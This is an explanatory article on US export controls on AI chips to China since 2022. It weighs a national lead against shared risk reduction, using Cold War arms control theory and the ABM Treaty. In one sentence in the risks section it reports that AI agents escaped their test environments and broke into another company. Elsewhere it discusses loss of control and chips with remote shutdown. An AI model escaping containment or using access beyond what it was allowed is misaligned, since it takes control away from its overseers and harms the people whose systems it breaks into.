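# US compute policy toward China: keeping a lead or reducing shared risk

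## Chips, export controls and the two aims

Since October 2022, companies have needed the US government's permission to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to customers in China, and for most of that time officials have presumed the answer is no. The controls also cover the machines and software with which China might make such chips itself and, since November 2026, some of the data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. US officials have mostly defended the controls as a way of staying ahead. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in 2022 that the country must keep as large a lead as possible. Arms control, the other long-standing way of dealing with a dangerous rival, aims to make the rivalry less dangerous for both sides. People who study AI policy disagree about which of these purposes the chip controls should serve, and the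 answer affects nearly every detail of the rules.

### What compute does

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Training repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. Running the finished model also requires arithmetic for every answer. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that a developer with many chips can also run more of the experiments that lead to better methods.

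The second use has become more important since the controls began. Many models now perform better when their operators let them use more compute on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models keep improving well beyond the most compute they used on any one task in training. So a country short of chips may get less out of the same model.

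AI research speeds up by less than the increase in compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a laboratory with about 3.5 times a rival's compute might do research only 1.9 times as fast, because some of the work cannot be done in parallel. Deployment scales better. With equally good models, twice the compute can run roughly twice as many AI workers, in offices or in an army.

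Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result, by half every eight months according to CNAS. At that rate, a model that takes 8,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 chips two years from now. Withholding chips can therefore delay a rival from reaching a particular capability, but it is a poor way to prevent it permanently. Meanwhile, the frontier, meaning models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, keeps advancing, and reaching it takes more hardware each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

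### Why governments reach for the chips

Algorithms spread easily, and customs checks cannot stop them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. CNAS notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators: it is detectable, excludable (a government can keep someone from having it) and quantifiable.

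Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, or the things needed to make them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, described the supply chain in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). Nvidia, an American chip designer, had an estimated 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, partly because so much AI software runs on its CUDA programming platform. Three companies, all based in the United States, led the market for chip design software. Every advanced chip factory in the world depended on American tools, and often on American technicians to repair them. Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* concludes that the United States and four friendly countries, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, together hold virtually every critical point in the chain.

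The United States uses this dependence through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over certain chips that foreign companies make abroad with American tools or software. A factory in Taiwan that ignored the rule would risk losing access to those tools.

Hardware controls are unlikely to stop AI improvements that don't require more compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates these from improvements that do, and its small-scale experiments found measurable gains from them. Controls can do more to slow the advances that need more compute, which the paper credits with many of the biggest jumps in capability.

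### Licences and thresholds

The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* guide defines an export licence as a government document that permits a specific export transaction. Most American exports don't need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles licences for AI chips. It reviews applications under a published policy of presumed approval, presumed denial or case-by-case review. When denial is presumed, a licence requirement is in practice a ban, which is how CSIS described the 2022 rules for China.

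BIS distinguishes advanced chips from ordinary ones mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to export a data-centre chip to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

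Buyers can easily get round a single cut-off by linking a larger number of weaker chips, so BIS added a lower line at a TPP of 1,600, which applies only to chips with a high performance density. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it roughly indicates how modern the chip is. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, which is above the 5.92 limit, so it needs a full licence. If the same TPP were spread over 800 square millimetres, the density would be 3, and the chip would fall into a lighter category in which the seller notifies BIS in advance and waits for an answer. A third test, explained in a guide to the 2023 update by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. This test is meant to spare most gaming hardware.

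Chipmakers design their products to stay just within export limits. CSET reports that after the 2022 rules, which also restricted chips based on how fast they exchange data with one another, Nvidia and Intel disabled parts of their products and sold the reduced versions in China. BIS then dropped the data-exchange test and rewrote the thresholds.

Exporters need a license to sell China a chip that exceeds the thresholds, but the thresholds don't determine whether BIS grants it. Nvidia's H200 has nine times the processing power that the thresholds allow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In January 2026, BIS nevertheless moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, without changing the thresholds.

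### Buying, making and renting

A Chinese company that wants advanced compute can get it in three ways, and US officials have tried to close each of them.

The simplest way for a Chinese company to get the chips is to buy them from Nvidia or AMD or, if a licence is unavailable, from a smuggler or a front company in another country. Since 2023 the licence requirement has also applied to Chinese companies' operations abroad. In CSET's example, a foreign subsidiary of Alibaba cannot simply order chips that its parent may not.

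A company can also make the chips or have them made, either at a foreign factory or at Chinese factories, which need imported tools to produce advanced chips in quantity. CSIS described the 2022 controls as blocking this path at several levels, from design software to factory tools to the components China might use to build its own tools. Enforcement has had gaps. Chung writes that a compliance failure at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, gave Huawei millions of advanced chips. CSET explains that enforcement is difficult partly because a factory cannot determine a chip's TPP from the design file and has to rely largely on what the customer tells it.

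A company in Beijing can train a model over the internet on rented chips in, say, Malaysia, without any chip entering China. In 2023 this was still legal. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a licence when the seller knows that its chips will go into a data centre supplying Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equal to 2,500 chips at the 4,800 TPP threshold. BIS's announcement of the rule refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", using the term that has replaced "AI" in US government documents since September 2026.

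Even those who want the largest US lead disagree about renting compute to Chinese customers. Chung would rather lease them compute than sell them chips, because the American owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant, while a chip cannot be taken back once it is sold.

### The dangers, and two ways to rank a policy

Three possible catastrophes recur in the debate. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Parrack cites a milder case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that, with alignment still uncertain, AI must not keep improving itself without human oversight. The second is misuse, in which a state, a criminal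 group or an individual uses AI to carry out a cyber attack or make a biological weapon. The third is war between the United States and China, which AI could make more likely if either government feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage.

*Relative advantage* is the aim of being further ahead of a rival, whatever happens to the risk that both face. The lead may be in compute, model capability or months. *Mutual risk reduction* is the aim of lowering the dangers both sides face, whatever happens to the gap between them. A policy serves this second aim only if it reduces the danger to both countries.

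A hypothetical example shows how much the two rankings can differ. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and each country faces a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years.

| | US lead in model capability | Risk to the US | Risk to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 months | 10% | 10% |
| Policy A: tighter chip denial, and both sides cut safety testing to go faster | 12 months | 14% | 14% |
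| Policy B: both sides accept a checked cap on training | 3 months | 6% | 6% |
| Policy C: US laboratories stop the theft of their models | 9 months | 8% | 8% |

Someone who wants relative advantage ranks A first and B last, while someone who wants mutual risk reduction ranks them the other way round. A is worse for Americans too, at least on this table, so relative advantage is not the same as the national interest.

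A defender of the lead can fairly reply that the table omits dangers that fall on one country alone. With only a three-month lead, the United States might face Chinese military coercion that a twelve-month lead would deter. If that extra danger is 10 percent under B and 1 percent under A, and is separate from the shared risk, the total American risk is 16 percent under B and 15 percent under A, which makes A slightly better. If the extra danger under B is 5 percent instead, B is clearly better. Much of what sounds like a dispute over values is a disagreement about such probabilities, which nobody knows how to measure well.

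Policy C improves on today by either measure. Theft can give a rival the lead overnight, and it can give a dangerous model to people with no interest in safeguards. Parrack argues for slowing frontier research partly because the delay would give American laboratories time to secure themselves against spies. Controls on chipmaking tools may also serve both aims. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends them because they keep the number of advanced factories small, which would leave inspectors checking a future agreement with fewer places to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) bases its scheme on similar monitoring. If governments can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that their use is harmless, they can be confident that nobody is running a secret dangerous project.

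The overlap between the two aims could disappear. CNAS warns that Chinese investment, including close to $100 billion through a state chip fund, could in time produce a supply chain beyond American control. If denying China chips speeds that up, it will have reduced the US lead and made any later agreement harder to check.

### Three views and four questions

On one view, the United States should seek the largest lead it can and keep it. Chung calls for preserving China's shortfall in chip production and objects to treating export controls as bargaining chips in a trade deal. CNAS expects the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide to have critical leverage over the rules for using it.

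A second camp wants the two countries to agree now on limits they can both check. Some of the groundwork could begin in the United States. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, submit to an independent audit, and cap the share that goes to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would gain about a year, which they want governments to use to set up a more durable regime, such as an international agreement.

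The third view is that the United States should build its lead first and then use it to negotiate, on the theory that a rival who is behind will accept limits on better terms. Its near-term policy is the same as the first view's and its goal is the same as the second's, so it depends heavily on timing and on American leaders being willing to give up some of the advantage once they have it.

These views differ on four questions. How large is the American lead, and is it different when measured in compute rather than models? Does a larger lead ease the race by giving the leader time to be careful, or does it push the country behind to hurry? How does a chip shortage affect safety work at Chinese laboratories? Can the United States keep denying China chips while asking it to accept limits that both sides would have to trust?

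## What arms control is for

In the late 1950s the Western powers and the Soviet Union were officially negotiating disarmament, but few of the people involved expected to achieve it. A group of scholars, most of them American, proposed that the two sides keep their weapons but cooperate to make war less likely. They called this arms control, and people who propose limits on compute still borrow from the idea.

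### The 1961 definitions

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies share an interest in avoiding "a war that neither side wants", in minimising "the costs and risks of the arms competition", and in limiting the violence of any war that happens anyway. Michael Krepon reprinted their definition of arms control in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) and described it as the most widely used.

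H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) quotes a shorter wording, in which the purposes are to make war less likely and less destructive and to lower the cost of preparing for it. The longer version includes the risks of the competition as well as its costs, which matters for AI because an AI race could do great harm without any war.

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar whose *The Control of the Arms Race* also appeared in 1961, described arms control as "cooperation between antagonistic pairs of states in the military field". Everyone accepted that enemies might cooperate over trade or fishing. Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the new and stronger claim was that enemies had good reasons to cooperate even over their weapons, where people had assumed their interests clashed most.

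The definitions leave out several things that people often associate with arms control, including disarmament. Schelling wrote in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) that the new approach might cost more money than it saved, and that enemies might sensibly negotiate for more weapons, or different ones. Missile submarines, for example, are hard to find and likely to survive a surprise attack, so their owner need not fire in haste. Two countries might both be safer if each built more of them.

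Schelling also did not think trust was necessary. He thought that pretending to trust each other could stop enemies from seeing what they had in common. Ancient rulers who hated one another exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and even swapped spies so that each would get reliable information about the other.

Arms control also doesn't need a treaty. When Schelling wrote, the Americans and the Soviets had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything, and he supposed that each would probably start again if the other did. Bull, who had run the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit, came to think this was the normal case. In his paper for the Institute for Strategic Studies' *10th annual conference* (1968), he ranked unilateral action above agreements, and unspoken agreements above formal ones.

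Arms control need not leave the two sides equal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) describes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which gave the United States a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage. In exchange, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home. A deal that left the United States with more chips than China could therefore still be arms control.

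The definitions of arms control require an interest that both sides share. Usually each side's restraint also depends on the other's. Schelling wrote that the main sanction behind any agreement is the expectation that "each will abstain only if the other does".

### Stability, and the ABM Treaty

The early arms controllers worried most about a war that nobody wanted. If striking first gives a large advantage, a peaceful government may attack because it fears that the other side is about to. *Crisis stability* means that neither side has this incentive to strike first.

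Suppose a government values peace at 0, a war it starts at −60, and a war the enemy starts at −100. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that the enemy attacks. Once it puts that probability above 60 percent, attacking is the better choice, even though it would much prefer peace. Now suppose both countries move their missiles to submarines and hardened silos, so that starting the war is worth −95. The government would then have to be more than 95 percent sure of an attack before striking first made sense.

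Jervis objects that this reasoning leaves out how good the peace is. Suppose the same government expects to decline steadily if peace continues, and so values peace at −40. If starting a war is still worth −60, it should attack once the probability passes 33 percent. A country that expects to lose a long competition, whether in AI or in missiles, has less reason to wait. Jervis also thinks that the early theorists overrated crisis instability. He could hardly find a war in which both sides, immediately after it began, would have preferred to return to peace. He argues that most wars come from political conflicts that arms control cannot settle.

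*Arms-race stability* means that neither side gains by building more weapons. It breaks down when weapons that one country buys for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival buys more too.

Missile defence threatened both kinds of stability. Suppose a country has a shield that can stop 100 warheads and its enemy has 1,000. The shield is almost useless against a full attack. But if the country strikes first and destroys 900 warheads, the shield can stop the 100 that are left. The shield therefore makes striking first more attractive, and the enemy will probably respond by building more warheads.

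The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. Maurer follows its history from the mid-1960s, when President Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences but the Soviets at first turned him down. President Nixon then proposed a system with a dozen major sites, and in 1969 the Senate approved money for the first phase only because the vice president broke a tie. The treaty allowed each country two sites, which the two governments later cut to one. Each country remained able to destroy the other, which was the treaty's purpose for those who cared most about stability.

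Not everyone thought missile defence mattered so much. At the 1968 conference Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, predicted that defences would be too leaky to do much except add expense. If he was right, the main benefit of the treaty was the money it saved. Bull, at the same conference, thought the nuclear balance was already fairly stable, mostly because each government had protected its own missiles without any agreement.

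American motives were also mixed. Maurer distinguishes three purposes that governments have pursued through arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, wanted advantage. He believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviets could build, but he saw that Congress would not pay for it soon. He wanted a treaty to hold the Soviets back in the meantime. His department even sought four American sites for every Soviet one after the Soviets had accepted equal numbers in principle.

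The treaty didn't give him that ratio, but it left both countries free to do research and included a right to withdraw. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, after the technology had improved and Russia had refused to change the terms. Maurer argues that the withdrawal was less a betrayal of the treaty than what some of its American supporters had wanted from the start. For almost thirty years, the treaty served both people who wanted less danger for everyone and people who wanted an American lead.

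### The three purposes applied to compute

A compute agreement might reduce the risk of what Jervis calls a preventive war, which a country starts to stop a rival from pulling ahead. He thinks the early theorists neglected this kind of war. A suitable limit, such as a cap on the compute used in a single training run, would stop either country from making a sudden leap.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide cap of this kind. It cites two thresholds that proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny: 10²⁵ operations for a training run, and 10²⁰ operations per second for a group of linked chips. A cluster just below the second threshold, running at full speed, would reach the first in about 28 hours (10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds). So limiting the size of data centres would not be enough, and inspectors would also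 need to know what the chips were doing.

It is harder to see how compute limits would make a war less destructive. Armies would use chips to run cyber attacks, drones and targeting systems, and neither side would let the other count its chips during the fighting. Schelling observed that the limits enemies respect in wartime are simple and obvious, such as a border or a complete ban on nuclear weapons, rather than a quota. A rule against AI-run attacks on hospitals might last longer than a ceiling on military chips, but it would limit conduct and have little to do with compute.

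Hardware limits might help more in an accident. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss chips that would shut down, automatically or on a remote command, when a cluster passed an agreed threshold. That could help contain an AI system that its operators no longer controlled.

The third purpose, lowering the cost of the competition, is harder to apply to AI. Two countries that each cancel a missile save money and lose little, because the missiles mostly offset each other. If they each cancel a data centre, they save money but lose whatever the data centres would have done for businesses, hospitals and scientists.

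The *risks* of the competition fit arms control much better. If laboratories in both countries cut safety testing because they fear being overtaken, people in both countries face more danger, and neither government can safely slow down alone. Schelling and Halperin had this sort of problem in mind. A shared cap on training would address it, as might Larsen and Dean's cap on capability work if both countries adopted it. This is probably the best argument for applying arms control to compute, and it holds even if nobody wants a war.

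### Whether chip denial counts

The United States restricts China's compute without accepting a matching limit on its own. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, although its definition allows a first step by one country in the hope that the other will follow. EUNPDC, a European network of non-proliferation researchers, uses a looser definition that includes unilateral political commitments.

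Bull proposed a useful test in 1968. A government has ordinary defensive reasons to harden its missile silos, but Bull counted such a step as arms control only if the government took it because of an interest it shared with its adversary, or if the step at least advanced such an interest in practice.

Chip denial doesn't have the motive of arms control, because the two sides don't share its aim, which Sullivan described in 2022 as keeping as large a lead as possible. Denial also differs from the unilateral steps that Bull and Schelling discussed, in which a government changes what its own forces do. If the United States kept its bombers behind a certain line, the Soviet Union could do the same. A matching response from China to chip denial would be to withhold something American companies need, which would make the conflict worse.

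It is unclear whether US chip controls reduce the risk to both countries. If a shortage of chips kept a reckless developer away from the frontier, people in China might be safer too. But the shortage might also lead Chinese laboratories to skimp on safety, and the benefit would have to outweigh that harm. One test is whether a Chinese official who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe would want Washington to continue the policy. A Soviet official of that kind had reason to be glad that America put missiles in submarines, since a government with secure missiles is less likely to fire them in a panic. It is much harder to make a similar case to Beijing for chip controls.

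Someone could reply by citing Maurer's third purpose of arms control, advantage. On this theory, some states are more warlike than others, and arms control keeps the peace by keeping the peaceful ones ahead. Maurer's examples include the limits the victors placed on Germany in the Treaty of Versailles. Chip denial fits this broader meaning of arms control fairly well. But it also covers almost any attempt to weaken a rival, if the country doing it considers itself the peaceful one, and China could use it just as easily.

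Non-proliferation, the effort to stop dangerous technology from spreading, is a closer match. EUNPDC treats it as distinct from arms control, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries give up nuclear weapons, accept inspections, and are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would check how countries regulate frontier AI. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Rivals would still go without these chips at first, but they could get them by accepting and passing the checks. If the United States accepted the same checks, this arrangement would be much closer to arms control than the present policy is.

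Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, and he puts agreements with adversaries in the last phase of that plan. Countries outside the alliance could reasonably wonder whether that phase would ever come.

So chip denial as the United States has practised it since 2022 is not arms control in Schelling and Halperin's 1961 sense. It may still be good policy. They thought of arms control as part of military strategy, and never suggested that a country should do nothing else.

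### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in that fewer companies supply what it requires. Belfield notes that the nuclear-related goods on the main international control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He estimates that only five to ten companies would need close supervision. He adds that the case for his scheme would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

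Most AI chips do civilian work. The ABM Treaty also separated permitted equipment from forbidden equipment, by specifying things such as radar power and how each side could test its anti-aircraft missiles. Those rules relied on differences in hardware or on visible tests, but the same AI chip can help design a drug or a cyber weapon.

Private companies also own most of the chips. In 1972 the two governments controlled the missile sites they were limiting, and Nixon still had trouble with his own Defense Department. A president who signed a compute agreement would also have to bind companies with shareholders and customers. Belfield would therefore start with domestic rules, requiring companies to tell their government about large training runs and, later, to submit risk assessments before starting them. Companies that complied would be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

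Amy J. Nelson thinks private development is part of a wider difficulty. According to the bookseller Woodslane's description of her book, fast-moving technology and uncertainty make agreements more necessary but much harder to reach.

Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missile silos. Al Ramiah and colleagues use training compute as a stand-in because governments can measure it before a dangerous model exists. They reject capability tests as the main trigger because testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of. But as methods improve, training runs under a fixed compute limit will produce increasingly capable models.

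Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts could revise the limit regularly, using benchmarks to measure how much methods have improved. This would be hard within one country and harder between rivals, because each revision would help one side more than the other, and both would know it. Schelling described the same problem in 1960, noting that a satellite that seems a reassuring source of warning one year may look like an aid to a surprise attack the next. He also thought that the biases in individual measures tend to cancel out when negotiators combine many of them in one package. That might favour a broad agreement on AI over a single numerical limit.

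The deepest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that some of AI's danger comes from the technology itself. Missiles don't act on their own, and two countries with secure missiles can deter each other for decades. If an AI system escapes its developers' control, it makes little difference whether the rival's system is equally powerful. This strengthens the shared interest, because China and the United States would each benefit if the other's laboratories were more careful. But it weakens the usual remedy of a stable balance. A ceiling that applies to everybody would help against loss of control, and that is closer to the older idea of disarmament that Schelling wanted to get away from.

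### Gray's objection

The best-known critic of arms control was the strategist Colin Gray, author of *House of Cards* (1992). A summary of the book in the online catalogue LibraryCat describes his "Arms Control Paradox", which holds that the more countries want to fight each other, the less interest they have in arms control. H-Diplo/ISSF quotes his shorter version, that "arms control works best when least needed".

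Gray's supporters still make this argument. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, stresses his view that arms control must fail between hostile states, particularly when the opponent is authoritarian. It adds that governments which value the process for its own sake are slow to act when the other side cheats. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Americans wrongly assume their opponents want the same things they do.

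The history gives Gray some support. Jervis observed in 1991 that progress on arms control became far easier once Mikhail Gorbachev began to liberalise the Soviet Union. Bull conceded that none of the 1960s treaties had much effect on the military competition, though he valued them as signs that the two governments could agree on something.

The ABM Treaty is a better example for the other side of the argument. Nixon signed it with Leonid Brezhnev, who led a repressive and hostile government, while the United States was still fighting in Vietnam. Gray could answer that Congress was unlikely to fund what the Americans gave up. That is partly true, but the Soviets accepted limits too, and Laird thought those limits were worth having.

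Bauer replies to the paradox by pointing to softer measures, such as exchanging information and building confidence. These require less of rivals than weapons cuts do, so they may be possible when relations are bad.

A stronger reply is that the paradox is about countries that want to fight, so it applies much less to accidents and other outcomes that both sides would hate. Jervis notes that even the enemies of the Second World War refrained from using poison gas on each other. The United States and China don't need friendly relations to prefer that neither loses control of a powerful AI system, though both governments would have to believe that the danger is real.

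Gray's supporters have a stronger argument about cheating. Schelling himself warned that cheating matters more when both sides have few weapons, because a small secret advantage is then more significant. A compute cap could create the same problem, since one hidden training run might put the cheater well ahead, while a few extra missiles would have changed little in 1972. Anyone who proposes such a cap has to show that inspectors would find a hidden run in time for the other side to respond.

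## What US chip rules since 2022 say and do

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the United States issued the first of its chip rules, Jake Sullivan discussed export controls in a speech mostly about other subjects. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private foundation that works on technology and national security. He said that the government had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, a policy he called a "sliding scale". For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

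A fixed limit on chip exports and one that rises as American chips improve both keep the United States ahead, but the fixed limit becomes stricter with each improvement. Suppose the best American chip has a TPP (the processing-power score in the export rules) of 16,000, each new generation doubles it, and China may buy chips two generations old, with a TPP of 4,000. Two generations later, the best American chip has a TPP of 64,000. If the limit has risen to 16,000, the American chip is still four times as powerful as the best one China can buy. If the limit has stayed at 4,000, it is sixteen times as powerful.

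Sullivan also said that allied restrictions during the war in Ukraine had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that good controls could hurt adversaries and eventually weaken them on the battlefield. He did not mention any danger from AI that the United States and China might share.

### From the first rule to the diffusion framework

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met the 4,800 processing threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, which must constantly share results. Nvidia's A100 had a link speed of exactly 600, so Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold that version in China as the A800.

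The rule also covered chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the limits: logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. BIS would by default deny licences for equipment for Chinese-owned factories that made any of these, and would judge foreign-owned factories in China case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such factories.

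BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of computing power to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. It applied them to the whole country because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces. BIS argued that this policy made it hard for an exporter to know whether a product would end up in a weapons programme.

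BIS also raised concerns about China's nuclear missiles, quoting a US intelligence assessment that China was building a force that was larger, more diverse, on higher alert and "more survivable". Schelling would have disliked the higher alert, but he wanted both sides to have missiles that could survive an attack. Treating survivable Chinese missiles as a problem makes much more sense for a government that wants military advantage than for one that wants stability.

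In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and adopted the thresholds based on processing power and density. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries to stop chips from reaching China through them. BIS presumed approval for most of the added countries, but denial for China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies headquartered in any of them.

The stated reason was still military. *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, quotes the Commerce Department describing the restricted chips as "critical for military advantage". BIS added that China wanted the chips to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. It also defended issuing the 2022 rule with almost no warning, writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile tools and components.

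In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. This memory consists of chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* set the threshold at a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes a second from 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3, so it is restricted. BIS also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies and other organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need special licences. The stated aim was to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for military use. The memory restriction also made it harder for Huawei to build AI processors that could replace Nvidia's.

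The most ambitious rule was the diffusion framework, issued in January 2025 in the administration's last week. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with terms that varied by country. Eighteen close allies could have bought nearly as many chips as they liked, while China and other embargoed countries would have remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country would have been limited to about 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to some 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the chip that the 2022 rule had kept out of China. The framework would also have restricted exports of the parameters, or weights, of the most powerful closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights.

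Companies in the middle group could get more chips by accepting conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those willing to accept safety and security measures. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that data-centre operators would have had to meet baseline security standards from January 2026. The framework also protected the American lead directly by requiring American companies with the broadest authorisation to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

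In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster attributes this to protests from industry and allied governments. BIS promised a replacement, but for more than a year companies did not know what it would be.

### Reversals in 2025

Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to stay below the 2023 thresholds. It was much weaker than the H100 at raw calculation but had fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of related charges of up to $5.5 billion.

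Three months later the government reversed itself, and Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China resumed shipments of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. He also said selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

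The third change that year came in September, when BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, which closed an easy way around the list. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to a trade truce in South Korea, and the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In return, China suspended its new worldwide controls on rare-earth exports.

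### The H200 and rented compute

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25 percent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January, making chips eligible for case-by-case review if they had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

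Most of the conditions protect American supply. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need. Shipments to China of a product such as Nvidia's H200 may not exceed half the number shipped to American users. An American laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The Chinese buyer must screen the customers who use its data centre, and the exporter must list remote users linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

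The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. Nvidia's chips come from a factory in Taiwan, so to qualify they would have to enter the United States on their way to China, and the administration could collect its 25 percent as a tariff on entry.

BIS wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This aim is much weaker than Sullivan's. It resembles the sliding scale he had rejected, because China could buy a good chip once American companies had a better one. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, stayed off limits.

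The opening had little effect. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a December news report that relays Bloomberg's coverage. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, as it has since November 2023. Morrison Foerster reports that companies had been unsure which older guidance still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion framework, because the framework had restated some of it.

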